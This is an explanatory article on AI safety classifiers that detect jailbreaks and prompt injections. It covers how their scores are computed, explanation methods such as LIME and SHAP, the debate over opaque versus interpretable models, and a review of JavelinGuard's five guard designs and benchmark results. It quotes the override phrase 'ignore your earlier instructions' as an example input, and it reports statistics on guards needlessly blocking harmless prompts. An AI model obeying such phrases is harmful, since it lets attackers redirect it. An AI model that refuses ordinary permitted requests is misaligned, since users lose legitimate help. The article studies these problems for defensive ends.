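# Why more accurate AI safety classifiers can be harder to explain: ensembles, attention pooling and multi-task training

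## How a safety classifier blocks a message, and what counts as explaining the block

A safety classifier, or guard model, labels the messages going into or out of a language model as safe or unsafe, so that the software around it can block the unsafe ones. It runs separately from the language model, so an operator can change what it blocks without retraining the language model. Some guards, such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, are themselves language models with billions of parameters. Others are small classifiers built on an encoder, a network that turns text into vectors but doesn't generate text. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) links renewed interest in these small classifiers to the 2024 release of ModernBERT, a successor to the encoder BERT. Much of their appeal is speed. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) measured 8 to 15 milliseconds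 per prompt for their own encoder guards, compared with a published figure of about 59 milliseconds for a one-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on the same type of chip.

Guard models make mistakes, including blocking harmless requests. Developers reduce these mistakes by combining several models, weighting words with learned attention, or training one network on several tasks. These techniques can also make it harder to tell why a guard blocked a particular message. This concern predates guard models. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) observed that the most accurate models on large datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret, such as ensembles and deep networks.

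### From words to a verdict

"How to kill a computer process?" is a harmless question, since killing a process means forcing a program to stop. Islam and Surdeanu pair it with "How to kill someone?" because "kill" appears mostly in unsafe prompts in their training data. A good safety classifier allows the first question and blocks the second.

A small guard first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The process question has seven, counting the question mark. The encoder then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers. In each of the encoder's layers, every vector takes in information from the others, so the vector for "kill" differs between the two questions. Longer messages produce more vectors, but the last stage, called the head, needs an input of fixed size. A pooling step therefore combines the vectors into one, most simply by averaging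 them. The head, usually a single layer, turns the pooled vector into a score. If the score passes the developer's threshold, the software blocks the message. Sharanga, the simplest of the five guards in *JavelinGuard* (2025), has this design, with ModernBERT as the encoder, mean pooling and one linear head.

The arithmetic after the encoder is short. Let h_t be the vector of token t in a text of T tokens. Mean pooling, in the form that *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) gives, is

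$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

A linear head multiplies each number in this average by a learned weight, sums the results and adds a constant b. Because averaging and weighting are both linear, the score s splits exactly into one term per token vector:

$$s = w \cdot \bar{h} + b = b + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{T}\, w \cdot h_t$$

The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts s into a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the probability that the message is unsafe.

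For example, suppose the vector at "kill" contributes +0.70, the vectors at "computer" and "process" contribute −0.20 and −0.30, the other four contribute nothing, and b is −0.60. Then s is −0.40 and p is about 0.40. A guard would allow the question at a threshold of 0.5 but block it at 0.25. The text and the network are the same in both cases, so a complete explanation of the block has to include the threshold.

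### Why the exact split is not yet an explanation

The three contributions are the effects of three vectors, and by the last layer each vector also holds a good deal of information from other words, so the contributions can't be read as the effects of three words alone. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much of each vector in BERT came from the token at its own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. The token usually remained the largest single contributor, but most of the vector came from the rest of the text.

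Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, followed single words through a BERT classifier for film reviews. For the word "ashamed", they found the vocabulary entries closest to its vector after each of the twelve layers. Up to the ninth layer, the closest entry was "ashamed". After the twelfth, it was a marker that separates texts, followed by "2005", "courses", "1985" and "productive". This is only one word in one review, and Brunner and colleagues could often recover the original token from late vectors with a trained mapping. But recovering the token doesn't show that the vector carries only that word's information.

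In the process question, the vector at "kill" may therefore already reflect the benign sense. The encoder could have mixed in enough information from "process" to lower that vector's contribution from, say, +1.50 to +0.70, and the sum would not include that reduction in the contribution from "process". The split is exact for pooling and the head, but it leaves out the encoder, where most of the computation takes place.

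*DePass* (2025) tries to extend the split to the input words. It divides each hidden vector into one part per input token and tracks the parts through the layers so that they always sum to the final output. But "kill" and "process" affect the score jointly, so how much of that effect each word gets depends on the rule used to divide it, and a different rule would give different numbers with the same total.

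### Two kinds of error

A guard's false positive rate is the share of safe messages it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of unsafe messages it lets through. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports results for one BERT guard at two thresholds. The figures below scale those results to 100 unsafe and 100 safe messages.

| | Blocked at 0.48 | Let through at 0.48 | Blocked at 0.13 | Let through at 0.13 |
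|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unsafe messages | 86 | 14 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 safe messages | 6 | 94 | 59 | 41 |

At the higher threshold, the false positive rate is 6% and the false negative rate is 14%. The lower threshold produces no false negatives in this test set, but it blocks 59% of the safe messages.

Most papers on guards condense such a table into one number, F1. It combines precision, the share of blocked messages that really are unsafe (86 of 92 at the higher threshold), with recall, the share of unsafe messages that the guard blocks (86 of 100). F1 is their harmonic mean:

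$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This gives an F1 of 0.90 at the higher threshold and 0.77 at the lower. F1 for the unsafe class leaves out the 94 safe messages that the guard rightly let through, so it can hide how often ordinary users are blocked by mistake. It also changes with the threshold. One of Islam and Surdeanu's guards scored about 67% on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts of which fewer than 7% are unsafe, and 75% after they tuned the threshold on separate data without changing the network.

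When most traffic is harmless, even a modest false positive rate blocks many harmless messages. At the default threshold of 0.25, one version of the classifier in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) blocks 5.4% of harmless prompts. *Reflex-Guard* suggests sending prompts that score near the threshold to a human reviewer or a slower language model.

Questions like the one about the computer process are known to cause these errors. XSTest, a set of prompts for finding needless blocks, includes the harmless "how to kill a Python process?" Islam and Surdeanu trained the same plain classifier on different datasets and ran each version on XSTest. The version trained on AEGIS2.0 blocked 38.8% of the harmless prompts, and the version trained on WildGuardMix blocked 5.6%. Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite, which are larger and newer, have a related problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that they became more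 likely to block harmless prompts as the prompts contained more words typical of attacks. The paper's own guard blocked none of these prompts.

### Three ways to raise accuracy

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models by voting, averaging or summing. If the models make different mistakes, some of the mistakes cancel out. The models may be whole guards, or the small decision trees in a random forest used as the head.

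Attention pooling replaces the plain average with a weighted one, and the model computes the weights for each text. In a message of 1,000 tokens, plain averaging gives each token a thousandth of the total weight, so a short harmful request inside a long harmless document may barely change the score. Learned weights can correct for this by giving the request's tokens a larger share.

Multi-task training fits one shared encoder to several labels at once using a combined loss. Islam and Surdeanu train their guard to predict both whether a prompt is unsafe and which of its words make it so. The second label gives the encoder more information about each training example, and what it learns for one task may help with the other.

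### What an explanation has to explain

A user who asks why the guard blocked the process question wants an explanation of one decision, while a developer deciding whether to deploy the guard needs to know how it behaves across all messages. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, connected the first kind of explanation to trust in a prediction and the second to trust in a model. They pointed out that a feature can matter a great deal in one case and very little overall. For example, the word "computer" may be why the guard blocked the process question but be irrelevant to nearly every other message.

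Explaining a single decision can still expose a fault in the whole model that its accuracy doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94% of unseen posts right. An explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier had relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

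An explanation can be convincing without being true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the process that led to the prediction). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) keeps this distinction and adds utility (whether the explanation helps people do what they are trying to do).

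Suppose the guard blocks "How to kill a computer process?" and displays the reason "Stopping a process can disable security software", but allows "How to stop a computer process?" Both questions pose the same risk to security software, so the word "kill" must account for the different decisions. The displayed reason is plausible, because a reviewer could easily accept it, but unfaithful, because it isn't why the guard blocked the question. The reviewer may start rewriting the policy on security software while the guard continues to block programmers for using words like "kill".

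Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when much depends on the answer, as when a judge relies on a model's forecast of reoffending. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection with how the model reached its answer. People also can't check faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need one. Checking takes experiments, such as removing the highlighted words and recomputing the score. Language models' explanations of their own answers deserve particular caution. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*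 (2024) argues that training on human feedback may favour explanations that sound right over faithful ones.

### What LIME and SHAP compute

Most guards come with no explanation, so analysts often compute one afterwards. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, need only the guard's outputs. Both produce an attribution, one number per word, and Lundberg and Lee showed that both describe the guard by the same kind of simple sum:

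$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i} \phi_i z_i$$

Here z_i is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing, and φ_i is the number the method assigns to that word.

LIME, a method from Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of the message with random words removed and runs the guard on each. It then fits the sum above to the resulting scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. When Islam and Surdeanu applied LIME to a guard, they used 1,500 altered copies per prompt and kept at most 25 words. The fit describes how the guard behaves near one message and may be badly wrong for messages that differ more from it.

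SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, starts from a baseline with no words known, adds the words one at a time and records how much the score changes at each step. Each change depends on which words are already there, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. In an example where only "kill" and "process" vary, with the rest of the question fixed and the scores again invented, the guard gives 0.10 with neither word, 0.90 with "kill" alone, 0.05 with "process" alone and 0.40 with both. Adding "kill" first raises the score by 0.80, and adding it second raises it by 0.35, so its SHAP value is the average, +0.575. For "process" the changes are −0.05 and −0.50, which average −0.275. The two values sum to 0.30, the difference between the baseline of 0.10 and the actual score of 0.40. The original version of LIME doesn't guarantee that its values will sum to this difference.

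The number of word combinations doubles with each added word, so for longer messages SHAP has to estimate the averages from a sample. Both methods also run the guard on texts that hardly anyone would send, such as "How to a computer process?". A model's output on unnatural text can be a poor guide to its behaviour on real text. Conti and colleagues mention this problem, and in their own experiments they swap words for close neighbours instead.

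A single number per word also can't show how words act in combination. In the example, "process" lowers the score by only 0.05 on its own but by 0.50 next to "kill", and its SHAP value of −0.275 matches neither. The combination made the question look safer. Sun describes explanations that account for this by scoring pairs or groups of words. These explanations come closer to how the guard treats the question but take longer to read.

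## Three views on safety classifiers that cannot explain themselves

LIME and SHAP only approximate what a guard computed, so the operator of an opaque guard has to decide how much the missing explanation matters. Writers on medical AI have argued over the same problem for years. *To explain or not to explain?*, an analysis of clinical decision support software, describes three camps: people who think well-validated performance is enough, people who want explanations, and people who think only interpretable models can supply reliable ones. Guard developers divide slightly differently. Some put accuracy and speed first and rely on testing, some build an explanation into the classifier, and some have the guard write out its reasoning.

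### Testing in place of explanation

A missed attack does harm even if the guard's error can be explained. *JavelinGuard* compares its designs mainly on accuracy and response time, and notes that live moderation often requires an answer within 50 milliseconds. Computing an explanation for every message would slow the product down. Explaining a single prompt using LIME with 1,500 altered copies means running the guard 1,500 times.

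In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the ethicist Alex John London (2019) made the general case for relying on tests. Doctors often only partly know why a treatment works. In a passage that *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes, London argues that opaque machine learning is therefore not very different from routine medicine, and that careful empirical validation matters most. He writes that patients suffer when people rank explanations above validation. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls this position the "Validation View", which holds that the more accurate and reliable a tool is, the less anyone needs it explained. Some authors have suggested that putting interpretability first in medicine may be a "lethal prejudice", a charge that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answer in *The virtues of interpretable medical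 AI*.

The argument applies easily to guards. An operator can measure a guard's false positive and false negative rates on thousands of labelled messages before any customer uses it, whereas reading fifty explanations would not reveal either rate.

London grants that the most powerful methods often gain accuracy in ways that make it harder to see what the machine has learned. *JavelinGuard* lists limited transparency among the drawbacks of its most accurate design, and suggests other designs for developers who care more about interpretability. It also warns that attackers may invent new methods and that specialised fields such as healthcare may need a retrained guard. The possibility of new attacks weakens the comparison with medicine, because attackers rewrite their prompts until one gets through, whereas most illnesses don't change in response to a clinical trial. A classifier's good test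 result can therefore go out of date quickly.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* objects to the comparison on other grounds, arguing that a complex classifier may have more in common with an X-ray machine than with a drug. Hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines because the machines can fail in ways that people want to control. Justin Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides, found the case against black boxes compelling for systems that act autonomously but not for all unexplained medical AI. A guard usually acts autonomously, since it blocks a message before any person sees it. But needlessly blocking a question about computer processes does far less harm than a wrong diagnosis.

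If explanations revealed a serious fault that tests on varied data had missed, that would count against relying on tests. The newsgroup classifier that depended on the word "Posting" is close to an example, because it did well on unseen posts. But those posts came from the same collection as the training data, and posts from elsewhere might have exposed the fault without any explanation.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

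Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that for decisions such as bail and parole, developers should use models that people can follow directly instead of producing explanations of opaque models afterwards.

Part of her argument is that if an explanation matched the original model completely, it would be equivalent to that model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has no reason to trust it in any of them.

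An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still be wrong about what produced them. COMPAS is a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. Similarly, if many attacks contain both swear words and commands, an approximation of a guard might attribute its blocks to the swear words when the guard actually responds to the commands.

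Explanations can also leave out too much. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two heat maps, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. They show which part of the picture the network used but not how it used it.

Rudin's best-known claim is that the supposed need to trade accuracy for interpretability is a "myth". She reproduces a chart from DARPA, the American military research agency, in which models become less accurate as they become easier to explain, and points out that it is not based on data. On records from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed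 dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved accuracy far more than changing the algorithm did.

Rudin also has a theoretical reason for expecting accurate interpretable models to exist. On a finite dataset, many different models often do almost equally well, and she calls these the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model simple enough for people to follow. She doesn't claim that this model is easy to find.

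These examples mostly involve tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests, and Rudin says her claim is strongest for such data, whereas a guard receives raw text. The closest example to a guard in her article is the prototype network, which classifies a photograph of a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. The network uses the weighted similarities to determine the species, so displaying them shows a real step of the computation. A guard built this way could show which known attacks a message resembled, but how it measured resemblance would still be opaque.

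Islam and Surdeanu want guards to have built-in explanations because reviewers and auditors may need to check a block against company policy or the law. Their guard marks words as a second output alongside its verdict, whereas a prototype network uses similarities to produce its verdict. Rudin's argument therefore doesn't establish that the guard bases its verdict on the marked words.

### Replies to Rudin

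Defenders of after-the-fact explanations accept that they are approximations but argue that they can still be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximations can improve users' understanding of what a system does, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. This is a good answer to the demand for perfect agreement, but a weaker one to the COMPAS example, where the explanation may have pointed to the wrong factor. An analyst can at least test a guard's explanation for this problem by removing the words it cites.

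Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen and their co-authors stress that when a simple function approximates a black box, the black box still makes the decisions, according to HealthExec. Rudin uses the same point to argue for replacing black boxes, while they use it to argue against requiring explanations of black boxes in health care.

London points out that interpretable models often take far longer to train. Rudin concedes that they need more computing and more expert labour, but thinks they are worth the effort to avoid a flawed model when much depends on the decision. She also admits that there might be a high-stakes application that needs a black box, though she has not encountered one. How far her argument applies to guards depends partly on the consequences of a block, which are usually much milder than those of a denial of bail.

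Even if every approximation is wrong somewhere, it still matters how wrong it is. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a way to measure this for models that use tabular data. They rebuild a model's predictions from the explanation alone, by adding up the effects it assigns to the features, and check how closely the result matches the model on unseen cases. They also found that some widely used measures of explanation quality scored a deliberately damaged explanation higher than an intact one. A close match wouldn't resolve the problem in the COMPAS example, though, because a formula can reproduce a model's outputs using the wrong factor.

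### Necessary and observed trade-offs

A trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is necessary only if every possible interpretable guard makes more errors than the best opaque one. Benchmarks cannot establish this because they cannot test guards that nobody has built. They can establish only an observed trade-off, in which the interpretable guards built so far do worse, and even that requires a fair comparison. Rudin asks whether anyone should judge interpretable models by comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018.

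Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, made the distinction mathematical without defining interpretability. Let H be all the classifiers a developer might choose and H_I the subset that people judge interpretable. Let R(h) be the probability that classifier h gives the wrong answer. Because H contains everything in H_I,

$$\min_{h \in H} R(h) \;\le\; \min_{h \in H_I} R(h)$$

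The best interpretable classifier can therefore equal the best classifier overall but can't beat it. Developers rarely find the best classifier, though, because they have limited training data. The error of the classifier ĥ that they actually get has two parts:

$$R(\hat{h}) = \underbrace{\min_{h \in H} R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat{h}) - \min_{h \in H} R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

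Restricting the choice to H_I cannot lower the first part of the error, but it may reduce the second, since a smaller set gives the developer fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the data. Suppose the best possible opaque guard errs on 4% of messages and the best interpretable one on 6%. With little training data, estimation error might add 5 percentage points to the opaque guard's error rate and 2 to the interpretable one's, so the interpretable guard would do better, at 8% against 9%. With far more data, the additions might fall to 1 point and half a point, and the opaque guard would do better, at 5% against 6.5%. The amount of data alone can therefore make a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability appear.

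Limits on computing time can also create a trade-off between accuracy and readability. A developer might want a rule that blocks a message if it meets all the conditions on any one of three lists. Dziugaite and colleagues cite proofs that no fast algorithm can learn such rules in general, even when one fits the data perfectly, unless RP and NP, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe are different, are the same. A fast algorithm can, however, find a much longer rule that is accurate. An accurate and readable guard could therefore exist without anyone being able to find it in a reasonable time.

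Their model classes each classifier as interpretable or not and leaves out explanations of individual decisions, which are what a blocked user wants. It still clarifies what each side has to show. A single interpretable guard as accurate as the best opaque ones would show that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. Repeated failures to build one, after serious attempts, would not prove the opposite, but they would make Rudin's advice hard to follow for guards. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, already concedes that very small models almost always lose accuracy. Advocates of built-in explanations would face a different problem if those explanations proved no more faithful than ones computed afterwards.

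### Having the guard write its reasons

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) complain in *GuardReasoner* that existing guards "merely provide moderation results". Their guard is a language model that writes out its reasoning along with its verdict. They claim that this improves accuracy, explanation and the handling of new kinds of harm. If they are right, the trade-off between accuracy and explanation disappears, although the guard needs much more computing power than a small classifier.

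A reviewer can check written reasons step by step, which isn't possible with marked words. For the process question, a guard might write that the policy forbids help with violence against people, that "kill" here means stopping a program, and that the question is therefore allowed. If the guard blocks the question instead, the reviewer can look for the faulty step and see whether the guard seems to have misread the policy or the question. For such a record to serve as an audit trail, *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) requires the reasoning to apply the policy correctly and the verdict to follow from the reasoning.

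Wang and colleagues also concede that guards often break the second condition. A guard may describe a danger and then label the message safe, or block a message that its reasoning supports allowing. Their training raises a further doubt, because the guards in both papers learned to reason from arguments that another language model wrote after being given the correct verdict.

Reasoning that meets both conditions could still be unfaithful, since a single word might have decided the case. Whether that matters depends on what the reviewer wants. London quotes a definition from work on expert systems in which a justification shows that a system's action is reasonable by the principles of its field. A sound argument from the policy may therefore be enough to justify a block, but it won't help a developer who needs to know why the guard keeps blocking programmers.

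If experimenters changed the guard's written reasoning to support the opposite answer and its verdict usually stayed the same, the reasoning would not explain why the guard decided as it did. This would be true even if the guard were more accurate, because accuracy can improve without the stated reasons becoming any truer.

### Questions that divide the three views

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence can help to answer:

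- Does combining several models hide the grounds of a block, or does the difficulty come from the models being opaque to begin with? Three short rule lists that vote may still be easy to follow.
- Do attention weights reveal which words decided a case? If so, attention pooling would come with an explanation at almost no extra cost. If not, the weights may be no more informative than the two heat maps of the dog.
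- Does training on extra tasks help or hurt? Learning to mark unsafe words might tie the verdict to those words, or it might only teach the guard to produce convincing highlights.
- Are written reasons faithful, and if they aren't, are they still good enough for checking a block against a policy?
- Can testing replace explanation? It can if the tests expose the faults that an explanation would have exposed, including faults that nobody thought to look for.

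## What five classifiers of growing complexity gained and lost

The June 2025 paper *JavelinGuard* directly compares ensembles, attention pooling and multi-task training. It describes five classifiers, trained on 120,021 prompts and tested on nine benchmarks, that detect two kinds of attack on a language model. In a jailbreak, a user words a prompt to make the model break its rules. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email, to change what the model does.

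### Five heads on one encoder

The main version of each guard uses ModernBERT-large, an encoder with 395 million parameters. The guards differ in how they turn its token vectors into a verdict.

Sharanga, the simplest classifier, averages the token vectors and applies one linear layer, so its score splits exactly into one term per token vector. Mahendra replaces the average with attention pooling and the linear layer with a deeper head, which together add about 19 million parameters. Because the deeper head is nonlinear, Mahendra's score can't be split exactly in the same way.

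Vaishnava passes the encoder's vector for the whole prompt to a random forest of 100 decision trees. Each tree applies up to 20 yes-or-no tests to the vector, such as whether its 212th number is above 0.3, and the trees then vote. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2024) had already paired text encoders with forests, and the same settings performed best in its search. Ashwina instead gives the vector to XGBoost, which builds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs.

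Raudra, the multi-task design, has separate labels for jailbreaks and prompt injections, each with its own attention weights and deep head. The words "ignore your earlier instructions" could therefore count heavily towards one label and hardly at all towards the other. The developers trained Raudra with focal loss, which gives more weight to examples that the model classifies poorly. Despite the extra parts, Raudra has only about 5% more parameters than Sharanga.

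### Accuracy, errors and speed

The developers built one of the benchmarks, JavelinBench, from borderline cases, such as harmless prompts that look like attacks. It has 3,927 prompts, including 1,108 attacks. The numbers after the guards' names are version numbers.

| Guard on JavelinBench | Accuracy | Harmless prompts blocked | Attacks missed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raudra4.2 | 96.2% | 1.9% | 8.7% | 38.5 ms |
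| Mahendra1.1 | 94.5% | 4.4% | 8.3% | 38.5 ms |
| Ashwina | 90.2% | 2.7% | 27.8% | 16.2 ms |
| Sharanga7 | 88.9% | 9.1% | 16.2% | 37.7 ms |
| Vaishnava1.1 | 88.2% | 5.7% | 27.4% | 36.8 ms |

Mahendra misses about half as many attacks as Sharanga7 and blocks about half as many harmless prompts. Raudra misses about as many attacks as Mahendra but blocks fewer than half as many harmless prompts. Both take less than a millisecond longer than Sharanga7. The two tree-based guards block fewer harmless prompts than Sharanga7 but miss more than a quarter of the attacks. The general-purpose language model GPT-4o reached 91.3% and took about 800 ms per prompt, though the developers gave it only short instructions and didn't try to improve them.

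Three more benchmarks mix attacks with harmless prompts. ToxicChat has 10,165 chatbot prompts, and the developers count only its 204 jailbreaks as attacks. Galinkin and Sablotny used ImprovedLLM to train their own detectors. BIPIA tests prompt injections hidden in other material and has only 125 prompts.

| Guard | ToxicChat: harmless blocked | ToxicChat: attacks missed | ImprovedLLM: harmless blocked | ImprovedLLM: attacks missed | BIPIA: harmless blocked | BIPIA: attacks missed |
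|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raudra4.2 | 1.1% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 22.4% | 13.4% |
| Mahendra1.1 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 22.4% | 9.0% |
| Ashwina | 1.0% | 46.6% | 4.7% | 61.2% | 25.9% | 16.4% |
| Sharanga7 | 2.2% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 21.3% | 0.0% | 22.4% |
| Vaishnava1.1 | 0.7% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 60.6% | 17.2% | 20.9% |

On ToxicChat, Mahendra missed 4 of the 204 attacks, Ashwina missed 95 and Vaishnava missed 97. Their accuracies were still close, at 98.8%, 98.1% and 98.3%, because attacks are rare in this set. A guard that blocked nothing would score 98.0%, more than Sharanga7's 97.3%.

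A different threshold might have helped the tree-based guards on ToxicChat, where they blocked very few harmless prompts and could have blocked more, but it could not have closed the gap on ImprovedLLM. Vaishnava blocked 6.7% of the harmless prompts there and still missed 60.6% of the attacks, so raising its threshold to match Mahendra's 0.5% could not have reduced the number of attacks it missed. The same reasoning applies to Ashwina, and to both guards when compared with Sharanga7.

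The order reversed on BIPIA, where Sharanga7 had the highest accuracy of the five, 88.0% against 82.4% for Raudra4.2, a difference of seven prompts. Sharanga7 let all 58 harmless prompts through and missed 15 of the 67 attacks, while Raudra4.2 blocked 13 harmless prompts and missed 9 attacks. An operator who worried mainly about missed attacks would still have preferred Raudra4.2.

The last five benchmarks each contain only harmless prompts or only attacks. The four harmless sets are one from WildGuard and the three NotInject sets from *InjecGuard* (2024), which measure how often guards block harmless text. On average across these four, Raudra4.2 and Ashwina each blocked 5.2% of prompts, Vaishnava 6.0%, Mahendra 8.7% and Sharanga7 12.0%. The fifth benchmark, garak, consists of 6,690 attacks. Raudra4.2 and Mahendra caught practically all of them, with an F1 of 1.00, and Sharanga7 reached 0.989.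 Vaishnava scored 0.613 and Ashwina 0.579. Precision is always 1 in a set with no harmless prompts, so Ashwina's F1 means it caught about 41% of the attacks.

That figure conflicts with Ashwina's average accuracy over the five sets, which the same table gives as 91.0%. A guard that got 41% of garak right could average at most 88%, even with perfect results on the other four sets. Vaishnava's average is too high for the same reason. At least one column must contain an error, so the averages are a poor basis for ranking the designs.

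### How much the encoder matters

The developers also built Sharanga and Raudra on two other encoders, NeoBERT and EuroBERT. Changing the encoder sometimes made as much difference as changing the head. Switching Raudra from ModernBERT to NeoBERT raised the share of attacks it missed on ToxicChat from 3.4% to 43.6%, about as much as replacing its head with trees did, and lowered its accuracy on BIPIA from 82.4% to 62.4%.

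Sharanga improved with a different encoder. The EuroBERT version, Sharanga9, missed 5.4% of the attacks in ToxicChat, compared with 25.0% for Sharanga7, and 5.2% of those in ImprovedLLM, compared with 21.3%. Sharanga9 thus came near Mahendra on both sets with only a plain average and a single layer, although EuroBERT is larger than ModernBERT.

The developers list Vaishnava, Ashwina and Mahendra only with ModernBERT, so this paper doesn't show how the tree-based heads would do with a more suitable encoder. Galinkin and Sablotny's results suggest that the choice of encoder matters a great deal. They trained forests on the vectors of several encoders. On their own test set, the forests using an encoder from Snowflake and one from Nvidia did almost equally well, with F1 scores of 0.833 and 0.824. On ToxicChat, the Snowflake forest missed 81% of the jailbreaks and the Nvidia forest missed 30%,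 though the Nvidia forest also blocked 4.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.2% for the Snowflake forest.

Galinkin and Sablotny's forests also missed only 22% to 24% of attacks on their own test set, which comes from largely the same sources as ImprovedLLM, where Vaishnava missed 61%. The comparison is rough because Galinkin and Sablotny trained on a sample of the same data they tested on, but it gives some reason to think that Vaishnava is a weak example of what a forest can do.

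The designs differ in too many ways to credit any single technique. Mahendra has both attention pooling and a deeper head, and the developers didn't test them separately. Going from Mahendra to Raudra adds a second label, a second set of attention weights, separate heads and a different loss. Raudra's lower false positive rate on JavelinBench could come from any of these changes.

### How reliable the differences are

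*JavelinGuard* reports one result per guard and benchmark, with no repeated runs and no intervals. Some of the uncertainty can still be estimated from the size of the benchmarks. If two guards have accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n prompts, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side. For Sharanga7 and Raudra4.2 on BIPIA, the standard error is 4.5 percentage points. The interval around Sharanga7's lead of 5.6 points then runs from about −3 to +14, so the result is compatible with Raudra being the better guard. On JavelinBench, which is 31 times as large, Raudra's lead of 1.7 points over Mahendra has an interval of about 0.8 to 2.6. Ashwina's lead of 1.3 points over Sharanga7 is about as large as its own margin of error. The formula treats the two results as coming from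 separate samples, whereas the guards saw the same prompts, so these intervals are only approximate.

They also leave out the chance effects of training. A developer who trains the same design twice with different random starting values gets two somewhat different guards. Without repeated runs, nobody knows how large that difference is here. A gap of one or two points might disappear on retraining, but the gap between 4 and 95 missed attacks almost certainly would not.

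Another problem is that the training data include prompts from garak and from the jailbreak collection that makes up most of ImprovedLLM, the two sets on which Mahendra and Raudra come closest to perfect. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much such overlap can inflate a classifier's scores. He trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. For one language model, testing on unseen prompts from the same datasets gave an AUC of 0.996 (AUC is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt). When he kept each dataset out of training and then tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912, partly because a classifier can learn to recognise a dataset's formatting instead of an attack. Mahendra missed 1.1% of the attacks in ImprovedLLM, but it may miss considerably more from an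 unfamiliar source.

The timings need similar caution. On JavelinBench, Ashwina took 16.2 ms and Sharanga7 took 37.7 ms, even though both guards run the same encoder on every prompt and Sharanga7 adds only one linear layer to it. On the other three mixed benchmarks, their times are within 1.5 ms of each other. The paper doesn't name the hardware used for these timings, and a different machine or a lighter load could explain the gap. Hardware can affect speed far more than the choice of head does. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a later project that includes both of JavelinGuard's developers, reports that a related guard took 19 ms per message on a graphics processor and 474 ms on an ordinary processor.

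JavelinGuard's developers also have a commercial interest. Help Net Security's *Javelin MCP Security protects agentic systems and AI‑enabled applications* names one of them, Sharath Rajasekar, as chief executive of Javelin, which sells guardrails for AI systems. Its staff wrote borderline cases for the training data, and JavelinBench also consists of difficult cases, so the company's guards may have an advantage over competitors' guards. The company has less reason to favour one of its own five designs over another, and the paper reports that Raudra was outperformed on BIPIA.

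### What the interpretability ratings are worth

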